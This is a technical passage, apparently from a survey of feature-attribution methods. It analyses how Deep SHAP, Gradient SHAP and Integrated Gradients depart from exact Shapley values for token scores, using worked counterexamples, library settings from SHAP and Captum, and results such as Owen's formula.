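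Lundberg and Lee found that people agreed much more with SHAP values than with DeepLIFT or LIME. LIME fits a linear model to outputs near the input, with weights chosen by rule of thumb. The two studies were small, and the published comparison uses only the most common answer in each group, which hides how many people disagreed. The studies also used functions of two and three inputs, for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. They therefore support the Shapley value as a way of sharing credit, and the second study supports its use for max components. Neither tests how well Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values in a deep network.

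For the image test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase to change the network's prediction from one digit to another, such as from 8 to 3. They erased up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits. Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than the other backpropagation methods, including Integrated Gradients. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

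Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 experiment on 20 random images, using the same network and again masking 20% of the pixels. They compared LIME, the original DeepLIFT, a newer DeepLIFT with rules closer to Shapley values, and a method labelled SHAP. Methods with estimates closer to Shapley values performed better, which Lundberg and Lee took as support for the framework.

However, the curve labelled SHAP came from Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples, so the test has no separate result for Deep SHAP. The comparison was also uneven, because both DeepLIFT versions explained a normalised form of the layer before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. The closest thing to a test of Deep SHAP's own propagation is the comparison between the two DeepLIFT versions, in which the newer rules did better than the Rescale rule that Chen and colleagues later used for most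 of their experiments.

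## How Gradient SHAP computes token scores

Gradient SHAP needs only gradients, which it takes at random points between a baseline and the input. Deep learning software can compute these for any differentiable model, whereas Deep SHAP needs a propagation rule for every kind of operation in a network. Gradient SHAP's procedure is called expected gradients. It extends Integrated Gradients, an older method developed to address a weakness of plain gradients.

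### Gradients and saturation

Gradients can be zero where the output has levelled off, as in the two-input network from Shrikumar and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example with one input, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the unit is saturated. Probabilities also saturate, and a sigmoid's slope is about 0.001 where its output is 0.999. A classifier with an output near 1 therefore tends to have small gradients for every token, including the tokens that raised the output.

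### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. For a single coordinate $i$, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x,b)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered so far. In the example above, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

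Completeness holds in general because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)=\sum_i(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(b)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. This requires $f$ to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling are.

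Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that a method depend only on the function a network computes and not on how the network computes it. They call this implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients has this property because gradients do, while DeepLIFT lacks it. Their example uses two networks whose outputs agree for every input:

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

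At the input $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, which are also the exact Shapley values in this case. The Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

Integrated Gradients also satisfies two of the Shapley value's axioms. Inputs that have no effect get zero scores, and scores add up when networks are added together. Integrating gradients along any other path that moves steadily from baseline to input satisfies both axioms too, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines. The Shapley value also has this symmetry, but it averages over many paths, each of which switches the inputs on one at a time.

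Later work, including *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), derives Integrated Gradients from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore give only a weak reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value and no reason to think the two agree.

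A program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking the sum of the scores and adding points if it is off. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 points. These counts are for one baseline, so a background sample of 100 baselines with 50 points each would take 5,000 gradient computations.

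### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid this multiplication by drawing the baseline and the point on the line together. They define the score as an expectation over both:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

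where $b$ is a random member of the background sample and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This equals the average of the Integrated Gradients scores over the background sample. Each random draw gives an unbiased estimate of it from a single gradient.

Erion and colleagues developed the method to penalise networks during training for undesirable attributions, such as scores that jump between neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients was too slow to run at every training step, but their method needed only one draw per example per step because the errors average out over many steps. This result does not carry over to explaining a finished model's output for one text, because the errors then average out only over the draws for that text. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their own pictures of attributions.

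With $R$ draws, the estimate for token $i$ is

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_c\bigl(x_{ic}-b^{(r)}_{ic}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_{ic}},\qquad z^{(r)}=b^{(r)}+\alpha_r\bigl(x-b^{(r)}\bigr),$$

where $c$ runs over the coordinates of the token's embedding. It has the same form as the Deep SHAP score, with a gradient at a random point in place of the multiplier. The preparation is the same as for Deep SHAP, and the rest of the calculation runs as follows.

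1. Draw one baseline and one number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Move every coordinate of every token the fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input.
3. Run the network forward on this mixture, then backward to get the gradient of the chosen output.
4. Multiply each coordinate's gradient by its difference from the baseline, and add up the products for each token.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for all $R$ draws and average the token scores.

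Each draw requires one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens, so 200 draws take about as long as Deep SHAP with 200 baselines.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmark measures from the SHAP library, using synthetic data with correlated features. The measures mask or keep the features with the highest scores and record the effect on the model. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, mostly by small margins; on one typical measure, it scored 3.73 and Integrated Gradients scored 3.67. The test used tables of numbers rather than text, and it did not measure how close either method came to exact Shapley values.

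### The gap that a finite number of draws leaves

Expected gradients satisfy completeness in expectation, but an estimate from finitely many draws generally does not. By the chain rule above, the token scores from one draw sum to the slope of the output along the line at $\alpha_r$. The average slope over the whole line is the correct total, but the slope at one random point can be far from it.

For example, with the saturating function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, baseline 0 and input 2, the correct score is 1. A draw from the first half of the line between baseline and input gives a score of 2, and a draw from the second half gives 0. Five draws can only average 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2, so their average is never exactly 1. With $R$ draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is $1/\sqrt R$, which is about 0.45 for five draws and 0.07 for 200.

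Two sources of variation contribute to the error. If $A_i(b,\alpha)$ is the score of token $i$ from a single draw, and $\text{IG}_i(x,b)$ now stands for the token's total over its coordinates, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac1R\Bigl(\text{Var}_b\bigl[\text{IG}_i(x,b)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\text{Var}_\alpha[A_i(b,\alpha)]\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The first term measures how much the token's score depends on the baseline, so a varied background sample makes it larger. The second measures how much the gradient varies along each line, and it is large when the output changes abruptly. Suppose the output rises by 1 at a steady rate within a tenth of the line and is flat elsewhere. On average, one draw in ten then gives token scores that add up to 10, and the rest give scores that add up to 0. This total has a standard deviation of 3 for a single draw and about 0.2 when averaged over 200 draws. A classifier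 whose label flips somewhere between the two texts behaves much like this.

Systematic sampling can do better than independent draws with the same amount of computation. Running Integrated Gradients separately for every baseline removes the first term, and evenly spaced points usually reduce the second. Independent draws leave some baselines unused, about 13 out of 100 on average with 200 draws.

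Token rankings can be stable even when the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the token scores and the correct total, is large. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found four test cases in which more draws barely changed the rankings, but the sum still missed the correct total by more than the tolerance.

### The minimum function again

For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input $(2,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(2\alpha,\alpha)$. The second number is smaller at every point after the start, so the gradient there is $(0,1)$. The first number's score is therefore $2\times0=0$, and the second's is $1\times1=1$. Rescale gave the same scores, but the exact Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2.

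The straight-line path causes this error, not sampling. Every draw gives scores of exactly 0 and 1, so more draws won't change the result, and a completeness check will pass because the scores add up to the correct total of 1. Both numbers grow together along the line, and the first never limits the minimum, so its score is 0. The Shapley value also includes the order in which the second number is added first, and adding the first number then raises the minimum from 0 to 1. For one baseline, Gradient SHAP actually estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, which is related to the Shapley value and comes from the theory of cost sharing.

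Adding the baseline $(2,0)$ does not correct the scores either. The gradient along the line from this baseline to the input is again $(0,1)$, so the scores averaged over both baselines stay at 0 and 1, while the exact values are 0.25 and 0.75.

### The SHAP and Captum versions

Two widely available implementations are GradientExplainer in the SHAP library and GradientShap in Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods. Captum cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for the method, although the formula comes from Erion and colleagues. The settings below are from SHAP's current documentation and Captum's current source code.

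| | SHAP GradientExplainer | Captum GradientShap |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of draws | 200 | 5 |
| Default noise | none | none |
| Baselines | a background dataset | a set of baselines, or a function that returns one |
| Optional diagnostics | variances | completeness gap of each draw |
| Random seed | an argument of the call | no argument |

The number of draws matters most. Captum defaults to 5 and SHAP to 200, so the standard deviation of Captum's default estimates is about $\sqrt{200/5}\approx6.3$ times as large. With five draws, Captum also uses at most five baselines, however many the user supplies.

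Captum reports a completeness gap for each draw, which is the difference between the sum of that draw's scores and its change in output. In the saturating example, every draw gives 2 or 0 where the correct value is 1, so each gap is +1 or −1 even if the average of many draws is almost exact. The mean of the signed gaps is more informative because it measures how far the averaged scores are from completeness for the baselines drawn, which may differ from the whole background sample.

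Unless the user limits the outputs, SHAP explains all of them. This takes a lot of computation for a language model that predicts the next token, because the model has one output for every entry in its vocabulary.

### What added noise changes

Both libraries add Gaussian noise only if the user asks for it, although descriptions of Gradient SHAP often present it as part of the method, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does. In SHAP, the setting is called local smoothing, and SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* recommends it for smoother attributions that better capture correlated regions of an image. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input.

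The noise moves the end of the line as well as the point where the program takes the gradient. Captum adds it to the input first, and only then subtracts the baseline and picks a point in between. SHAP's TensorFlow code, which the blog post *背景知识* ("Background knowledge") reproduces, follows the same order. Each draw therefore explains a slightly different input $x+\varepsilon$, and the scores add up in expectation to

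$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(b^k).$$

The first term is a smoothed output rather than the model's actual output. For $f(x)=x^2$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the expected score from 1 to 1.25. With more draws, the estimate converges to 1.25. A comparison of Gradient SHAP with the exact Shapley values of the original text should therefore use zero noise.

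Noise can also give a score to a padding token or marker that is identical in the input and the baseline. Such a token normally scores exactly zero, but noise makes the two differ. The size of the disturbance relative to the embedding depends on the length of the embedding vector. Interpreto is a library for explaining text models, and its documentation page *gradient shap* gives an example with 20 draws, a baseline of 0 and a noise level of 0.1. In an embedding with 512 coordinates, that noise adds a vector with a length of about 2.3, which may be negligible or larger than the embedding itself, depending on the model.

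### Gradients between words

Like Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP has to work on embeddings rather than token IDs. Token 150 is halfway between tokens 100 and 200 in the vocabulary, but it may be unrelated to either. The easiest way to do this is to give the network embeddings as its input.

According to its source code, Captum's layer version of Gradient SHAP interpolates the model's original inputs rather than the layer's activations. It then takes the gradient at the chosen layer and multiplies it by the difference between the layer's activations at the input and at the baseline. If the original inputs are token IDs, this means interpolating between numbers that are only labels. Completeness can also fail at deeper layers, even with unlimited draws. Suppose one layer squares its input and the rest of the network squares the result. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to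 1, but the expected score at the layer is $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=2/3$.

Working on embeddings makes the gradients well defined, but the line passes through points that are not the embedding of any word. At $\alpha=0.5$, every position holds the average of a real token's vector and a baseline vector. Exact Shapley values for whole tokens never involve such averages, and if the baselines are real tokens, every position in every coalition holds a real token's embedding, even if the resulting text is odd. Deep SHAP runs the network only on the input and the baselines, while Gradient SHAP computes nearly all its gradients at points between them, where training has done little to constrain the network directly. Completeness still fixes the sum of the token scores, but how that sum is divided among the tokens depends on the network's behaviour at these points. For this reason, some variants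 of Integrated Gradients choose intermediate points closer to real words.

A zero baseline adds another artificial point, since the all-zero vector is not a token either. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. They report that the zero baseline worked well on their text networks but don't measure its effect.

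Real texts can serve as baselines if their lengths match that of the text being explained. Achara and colleagues used Captum's version without noise on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, two language models they had adapted to answer medical questions with four options. They explained a measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer. Their baselines were other questions from the training data, cut or padded to the length of the text they were explaining. They kept that text's position information and its attention mask, which tells the model which positions to ignore. They took 512 draws per question for SmolLM3-3B and averaged three runs of 1,024 draws for Llama-2-7B, far more than either library's default.

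They also reduced the coordinate scores to token scores in two ways. They ranked tokens by magnitude, the square root of the sum of squares, which is never negative, and checked completeness with the signed sum. The two can differ sharply. For example, a token with coordinate scores of 3 and −3 has a magnitude of about 4.2 but a signed sum of 0. Only the signed sum preserves completeness and can be compared with a Shapley value. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses the signed sum for a related method, gradient times input, to distinguish tokens that raise the output from tokens that lower it.

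## Mathematical results on the gap to exact Shapley values

Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP and the exact Shapley value for a background sample are all averages over single baselines, so the error for the sample is the average of the errors for each baseline. Most of the mathematics therefore deals with one baseline at a time. For one baseline, the expected Gradient SHAP score is the Integrated Gradients score, and using a finite number of draws adds noise to any gap between that score and the Shapley value. The worked examples all use a zero baseline.

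### Networks for which both methods are exact

If the model is linear, $f(x)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i$, the Shapley value of token $i$ is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. Both methods give this value, because the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere and Deep SHAP's multipliers are products of weights that add up to $w_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross state this result for a zero baseline in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. A single draw of Gradient SHAP is exact for its own baseline, so the only error comes from the random choice of baselines.

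Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove that their rule is exact for chains of linear models, but this result needs one more condition. The rule uses a multiplier of zero for any value that is unchanged from the baseline, which can cause errors even in linear chains. For example, if one stage computes $u=x_1-x_2$ and the output is $u$, then $u$ is 0 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. Both inputs therefore score 0, while their exact Shapley values are 1 and −1.

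Linearity is sufficient for exact Shapley values but not necessary. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per token, each token's Shapley value is the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients gives that change for any such model. Deep SHAP gives it if the network computes each function in its own branch, because completeness then holds for each branch. One example is a transformer without attention that processes each position separately and sums the results.

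Both methods are also exact for a ReLU network on a particular text if no ReLU switches between active and inactive across coalitions, because the network is then linear over the whole region between baseline and input. There is little reason to expect this when the network has attention layers and the baseline is far from the text.

### One hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give identical scores. Write the network as

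$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\,g(h_j),\qquad h_j=c_j+\sum_i w_{ji}x_i.$$

As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each $h_j$ changes at a steady rate from $h_j^0$ to $h_j$. The integral of the slope of $g$ is then easy to evaluate:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\sum_j a_jw_{ji}\int_0^1 g'(h_j^0+\alpha\,\Delta h_j)\,d\alpha=(x_i-b_i)\sum_j a_jw_{ji}\,\frac{g(h_j)-g(h_j^0)}{\Delta h_j}.$$

The fraction on the right is the Rescale multiplier. The identity holds for any single baseline, and for ReLU and other common activation functions. If $h_j$ has not changed, both methods use the derivative.

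Even when Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP give the same scores, those scores can differ from the exact Shapley values. The minimum function of two inputs can be written as a network of this form, since $x_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1)$. Both methods give its inputs scores of 0 and 1, but the exact values are 1/2 each. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

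The same function shows that both scores can jump after a small change in the input. At $(1.01,1)$ they are 0 and 1, and at $(1,1.01)$ they are 1 and 0, although the output is 1 and the exact values are 1/2 each at both points. Ancona and colleagues list continuity as one of the properties they want from an attribution method, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical scores.

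Errors can occur even when the tokens' effects do not oppose each other. Consider $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$. The output is 0 with neither token, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 2 with both. The first token adds 1 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3/2, which leaves 1/2 for the other. Rescale divides the output in proportion to the terms 2 and 1, giving 4/3 and 2/3. This split does not reflect that the first token can pass the threshold alone and the second cannot. RevealCancel also gives 4/3 and 2/3, because both terms are positive and it treats them as one player.

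These two small networks disprove a claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, that Deep SHAP is exact for compositions of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The taxonomy describes Deep SHAP as an extension of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, but Rescale gives the wrong scores for the minimum network, which meets these conditions with only one ReLU. RevealCancel corrects the scores for the minimum but not for $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, so the claim also fails under that rule.

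In deeper networks, Rescale and Integrated Gradients usually give different attributions. A unit in the second layer may not change at a steady rate along the line from the baseline to the input, because a ReLU below it may switch on partway. The taxonomy also reports an earlier result that the two methods coincide in the limit of small input changes, for networks of linear layers and monotone activations. This is correct for ReLU networks, since no unit switches partway along a short enough line from the baseline. But the limit doesn't bring either method closer to the Shapley values. For the minimum function at $(2t,t)$, both methods give 0 and $t$ for every positive $t$, while the exact values are $t/2$ each.

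### Why Shapley values of components do not compose

Deep SHAP can make an error even when the rule for every component is exact because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values. A simple example is the product of three numbers, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1 if all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so each token's Shapley value is 1/3.

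Suppose Deep SHAP uses the exact two-player Shapley values for each multiplication. The outer multiplication has two players, $u=x_1x_2$ and $x_3$. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2. The inner multiplication then divides $u$'s 1/2 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The final scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Counting the orders in which players arrive shows where the mistake is. A token gets credit here only if it arrives last and completes the product. In the outer game, $x_3$ arrives after $u$ in half of the orders. In the full game, $u$ reaches its value only once both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have arrived, and $x_3$ arrives after both in a third of the orders. The outer game treats a hidden value as one player that arrives all at once, although the value depends on several tokens. A token can also feed many hidden units. These units then change together, but the component's Shapley calculation adds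 them one at a time.

The gap grows with the number of multiplications. If a network multiplies eight tokens one after another, Deep SHAP gives the last token 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on down to 1/128 for each of the first two. The exact Shapley value is 1/8 for every token. Integrated Gradients is exact in this case, because each partial derivative along the line is $\alpha^7$ and its integral is 1/8.

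Deep SHAP's error has two sources, the rule inside each component and the chain rule between components. The k-partition approximation of Chen and colleagues addresses only the first. RevealCancel divides a unit's inputs at a threshold of zero, but Chen and colleagues allow other thresholds. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$, a threshold of 1.5 would put the terms 2 and 1 in separate sets and give the exact values, 3/2 and 1/2. At $(4,3)$, the same threshold would put both terms in the same set. Giving every input its own set would still leave the errors between components in the product example.

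### One function, several sets of scores

The exact Shapley value depends only on the outputs for the coalitions, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same exact values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* lists SHAP among the methods with this property, called implementation invariance, and DeepLIFT among those without it. In practice, the label "SHAP" covers both kinds of method, because Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass and so also depends on the implementation.

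For the pair of equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues, Rescale gave the exact values for one but not the other. The results differ because the networks subtract the constant 1 in different places. The first subtracts it in the argument of the outer ReLU, which rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The second subtracts it inside an inner ReLU, so the outer argument rises from 0 to 1 and the multiplier is 1.

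The three-way product has the same problem. Rewriting $(x_1x_2)x_3$ as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ doesn't change the function, but it moves the score of 1/2 from the third token to the first. The function is symmetric in the three tokens, so both results also violate the symmetry axiom.

No theorem about the function alone can therefore guarantee the accuracy of Deep SHAP. A guarantee would also have to account for how the network computes the function, because merging or reordering operations can change the scores without changing any output. Chen and colleagues accept that their method does not satisfy this axiom. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with axiomatic guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model.

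### The Aumann–Shapley value

Gradient SHAP does not depend on how the network is implemented, and it has no chain-rule error because the chain rule holds exactly for derivatives. It differs from exact Shapley values because it solves a different problem of dividing the output among the inputs. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with infinitely many players, each of whom has a negligible effect alone. Integrated Gradients applies the value from that theory to a function of finitely many inputs.

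Shapley values can be connected to Integrated Gradients by moving each token from its baseline to its real embedding in $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. A token's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps. With $m=1$, this is the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, a random ordering of all the steps tends to keep about the same fraction of each token's steps complete at any moment. The path therefore approaches the straight line from baseline to input, and each small step contributes its length times the gradient. In the limit, the scores are those of Integrated Gradients.

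For the function $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the first token's score is $(4m-1)/(6m)$.

| Steps per token | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| limit (Integrated Gradients) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The output is 1 only when both tokens are fully present, so the Shapley value divides it equally between them. Integrated Gradients gives the first token more because the output responds more steeply to it all along the line from the baseline to the input. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with networks whose inputs are whole functions, states the general theorem that, for a suitable class of games, the Shapley values of finer and finer partitions converge to the Aumann–Shapley value.

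The limit is a doubtful description of text. Ancona and colleagues question whether the theory's assumptions suit models with a limited number of inputs that may each have a large effect. A single "not" can reverse a sentiment score, and the word is either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi treat Integrated Gradients as another way of extending the Shapley value to continuous inputs. On that view, the gap is a difference between two definitions, but it is still an error when someone uses Gradient SHAP to estimate Shapley values defined over coalitions of tokens.

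For any fixed number of steps, the scores in the intermediate rows satisfy completeness, symmetry, linearity and continuity, and give zero to inputs without effect, for every continuous network. These five properties therefore don't single out the Shapley value, contrary to what Ancona and colleagues state. They do so only if the scores must also depend only on the outputs for whole-token coalitions.

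Splitting tokens into steps is also useful for embeddings, because the Integrated Gradients scores of a token's coordinates add up to the score of the token as a single player. A token's total is therefore the same whether tokens or coordinates are the players. Its exact Shapley value can depend on that choice, as in the earlier example of token A with two coordinates and token B with one. If the output there is the product of the three coordinates instead of their minimum, the exact values stay the same. Integrated Gradients then gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, which matches the exact Shapley values only when coordinates are the players.

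### Owen's formula

A theorem that Guillermo Owen published in 1972 puts the two values side by side. Let each token $i$ join a random coalition independently with probability $q_i$, and let $F(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ be the expected payoff. This function is the multilinear extension of the game. It equals $v(S)$ at the corners of the unit cube, where every probability is 0 or 1, and it is linear in each $q_i$ when the others stay fixed. Owen's result, which Chen, Covert and colleagues use to classify sampling methods, is

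$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)\,dq.$$

So the exact Shapley value is also an integral along a diagonal. We can check the formula first for a game whose value is 1 if all members of a set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Its extension is the product of the $q_i$ for the members of $T$. On the diagonal, the derivative for each member is $q^{|T|-1}$, which integrates to $1/|T|$, the equal share that the Shapley value assigns. Every game in which the empty coalition has value 0 is a weighted sum of such games, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as the basis of Shapley's uniqueness proof. Both sides of the formula are linear in the game's values, and adding a constant baseline output changes neither side, so the formula holds for every game.

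Now give each token a switch $\alpha_i$ that moves its embedding from the baseline at 0 to the real value at 1:

$$\tilde f(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)=f\bigl(b_1+\alpha_1(x_1-b_1),\dots,b_n+\alpha_n(x_n-b_n)\bigr).$$

By the ordinary chain rule, the Integrated Gradients score of a token is the same diagonal integral with $\tilde f$ in place of $F$. The two functions agree at all $2^n$ corners. Between the corners, $\tilde f$ follows the network, while $F$ interpolates between coalition outputs. The gap is

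$$\text{IG}_i-\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial(\tilde f-F)}{\partial\alpha_i}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Gradient SHAP's expected score is therefore exact if the output is affine in each token's switch, meaning that it changes linearly as one switch moves and the others stay fixed. $F$ is the only function with this property that has the given corner values. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) also proves a case in which Integrated Gradients on the unit cube match the Shapley values computed from the cube's corners. The proof uses each Shapley axiom once.

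Interactions between tokens are thus harmless on their own. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is affine in each switch, and the method is exact for it. Trouble begins when a token's effect is curved and that curvature interacts with other tokens. For a single term $\alpha_1^{k_1}\cdots\alpha_d^{k_d}$ with positive powers, the two values are

$$\text{IG}_i=\frac{k_i}{k_1+\dots+k_d},\qquad \phi_i=\frac1d.$$

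For a product of powers of the inputs, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values agree if all the powers are equal. For $x_1^9x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives 0.9 and 0.1, but the exact Shapley values are both 0.5. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) generalises this analysis. It expands a model in a Taylor series and describes attribution methods, including DeepLIFT with Rescale and Deep SHAP, as different rules for allocating interaction effects to inputs.

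Unequal powers arise in attention, for example in a step without softmax where token A supplies the query and token B supplies both the key and the value. The contribution to A's position is the query-key product times the value. With zero baselines and no constant terms, it depends on the switches as $\alpha_A\alpha_B^2$, which is the $x_1^2x_2$ example with B as the squared token. In the coalition game, the contribution is zero if either token is missing, so each token's exact Shapley share is 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to B and 1/3 to A. Deep SHAP with a two-player rule for each product gives half to the value and splits the other half between query and key. B then gets 3/4 and A gets 1/4, which is further from the exact shares. A real softmax makes the dependence more complicated, so these fractions illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the error in a language model.

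### Neither method is always closer

The attention example favours Gradient SHAP, but other networks favour Deep SHAP. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)+x_2-1\bigr)$$

at $(2,1)$. The output is 1 with both tokens and 0 for every smaller coalition, so the exact values are 1/2 and 1/2. Under Rescale, the argument of the inner ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, for a multiplier of 1/2. The outer ReLU has the same multiplier. The first token's score is $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, the second's is $1\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, and both are exact.

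Integrated Gradients follows the points $(2\alpha,\alpha)$. The inner ReLU switches on at $\alpha=1/2$. After that, the outer ReLU's argument is $3\alpha-2$, which is positive once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/3$. Both partial derivatives are therefore 1 on the last third of the line and 0 before it, so each averages 1/3. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

Raising the first input from 2 to 3 reverses the result. The first token alone now produces an output of 1, and the exact values become 3/2 and 1/2. Along the new line, the outer ReLU switches on at $\alpha=1/2$, and Integrated Gradients gives exactly 3/2 and 1/2. Both multipliers under Rescale are now 2/3, so Deep SHAP gives 4/3 and 2/3. Which method is more accurate can therefore depend on the input, even within the same network.

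| Function and input | Exact Shapley value | Deep SHAP | Gradient SHAP (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)+x_2-1)$ at (2,1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| The same network at (3,1) | 3/2, 1/2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ at (1,1,1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| $(x_1x_1)x_2$ at (1,1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| $x_1(x_1x_2)$ at (1,1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 |

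The ReLU rows use Rescale, and the product rows use the two-player rule. The last two rows show the same function computed in two ways. Gradient SHAP gives the same scores for both, while Deep SHAP is closer to the exact Shapley values than Gradient SHAP for one and farther from them for the other.

### How large the error can be

No bound on the error can depend only on the coalition outputs. The following network has a single hidden layer, apart from a direct term that two more ReLUs could supply:

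$$f(x_1,x_2)=C\,\bigl[x_1-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)\bigr].$$

At the input $(2,1)$, the function outputs 0 for all four coalitions, so both exact Shapley values are 0. The first two terms in the brackets form the minimum function, for which Rescale and Integrated Gradients both give scores of 0 and 1. For the last ReLU, both give 2/3 and 1/3. After subtraction, both methods give scores of $-2C/3$ and $2C/3$. With $C=30$, two tokens that make no difference in any coalition get scores of −20 and 20. These scores still pass the completeness check because they sum to zero.

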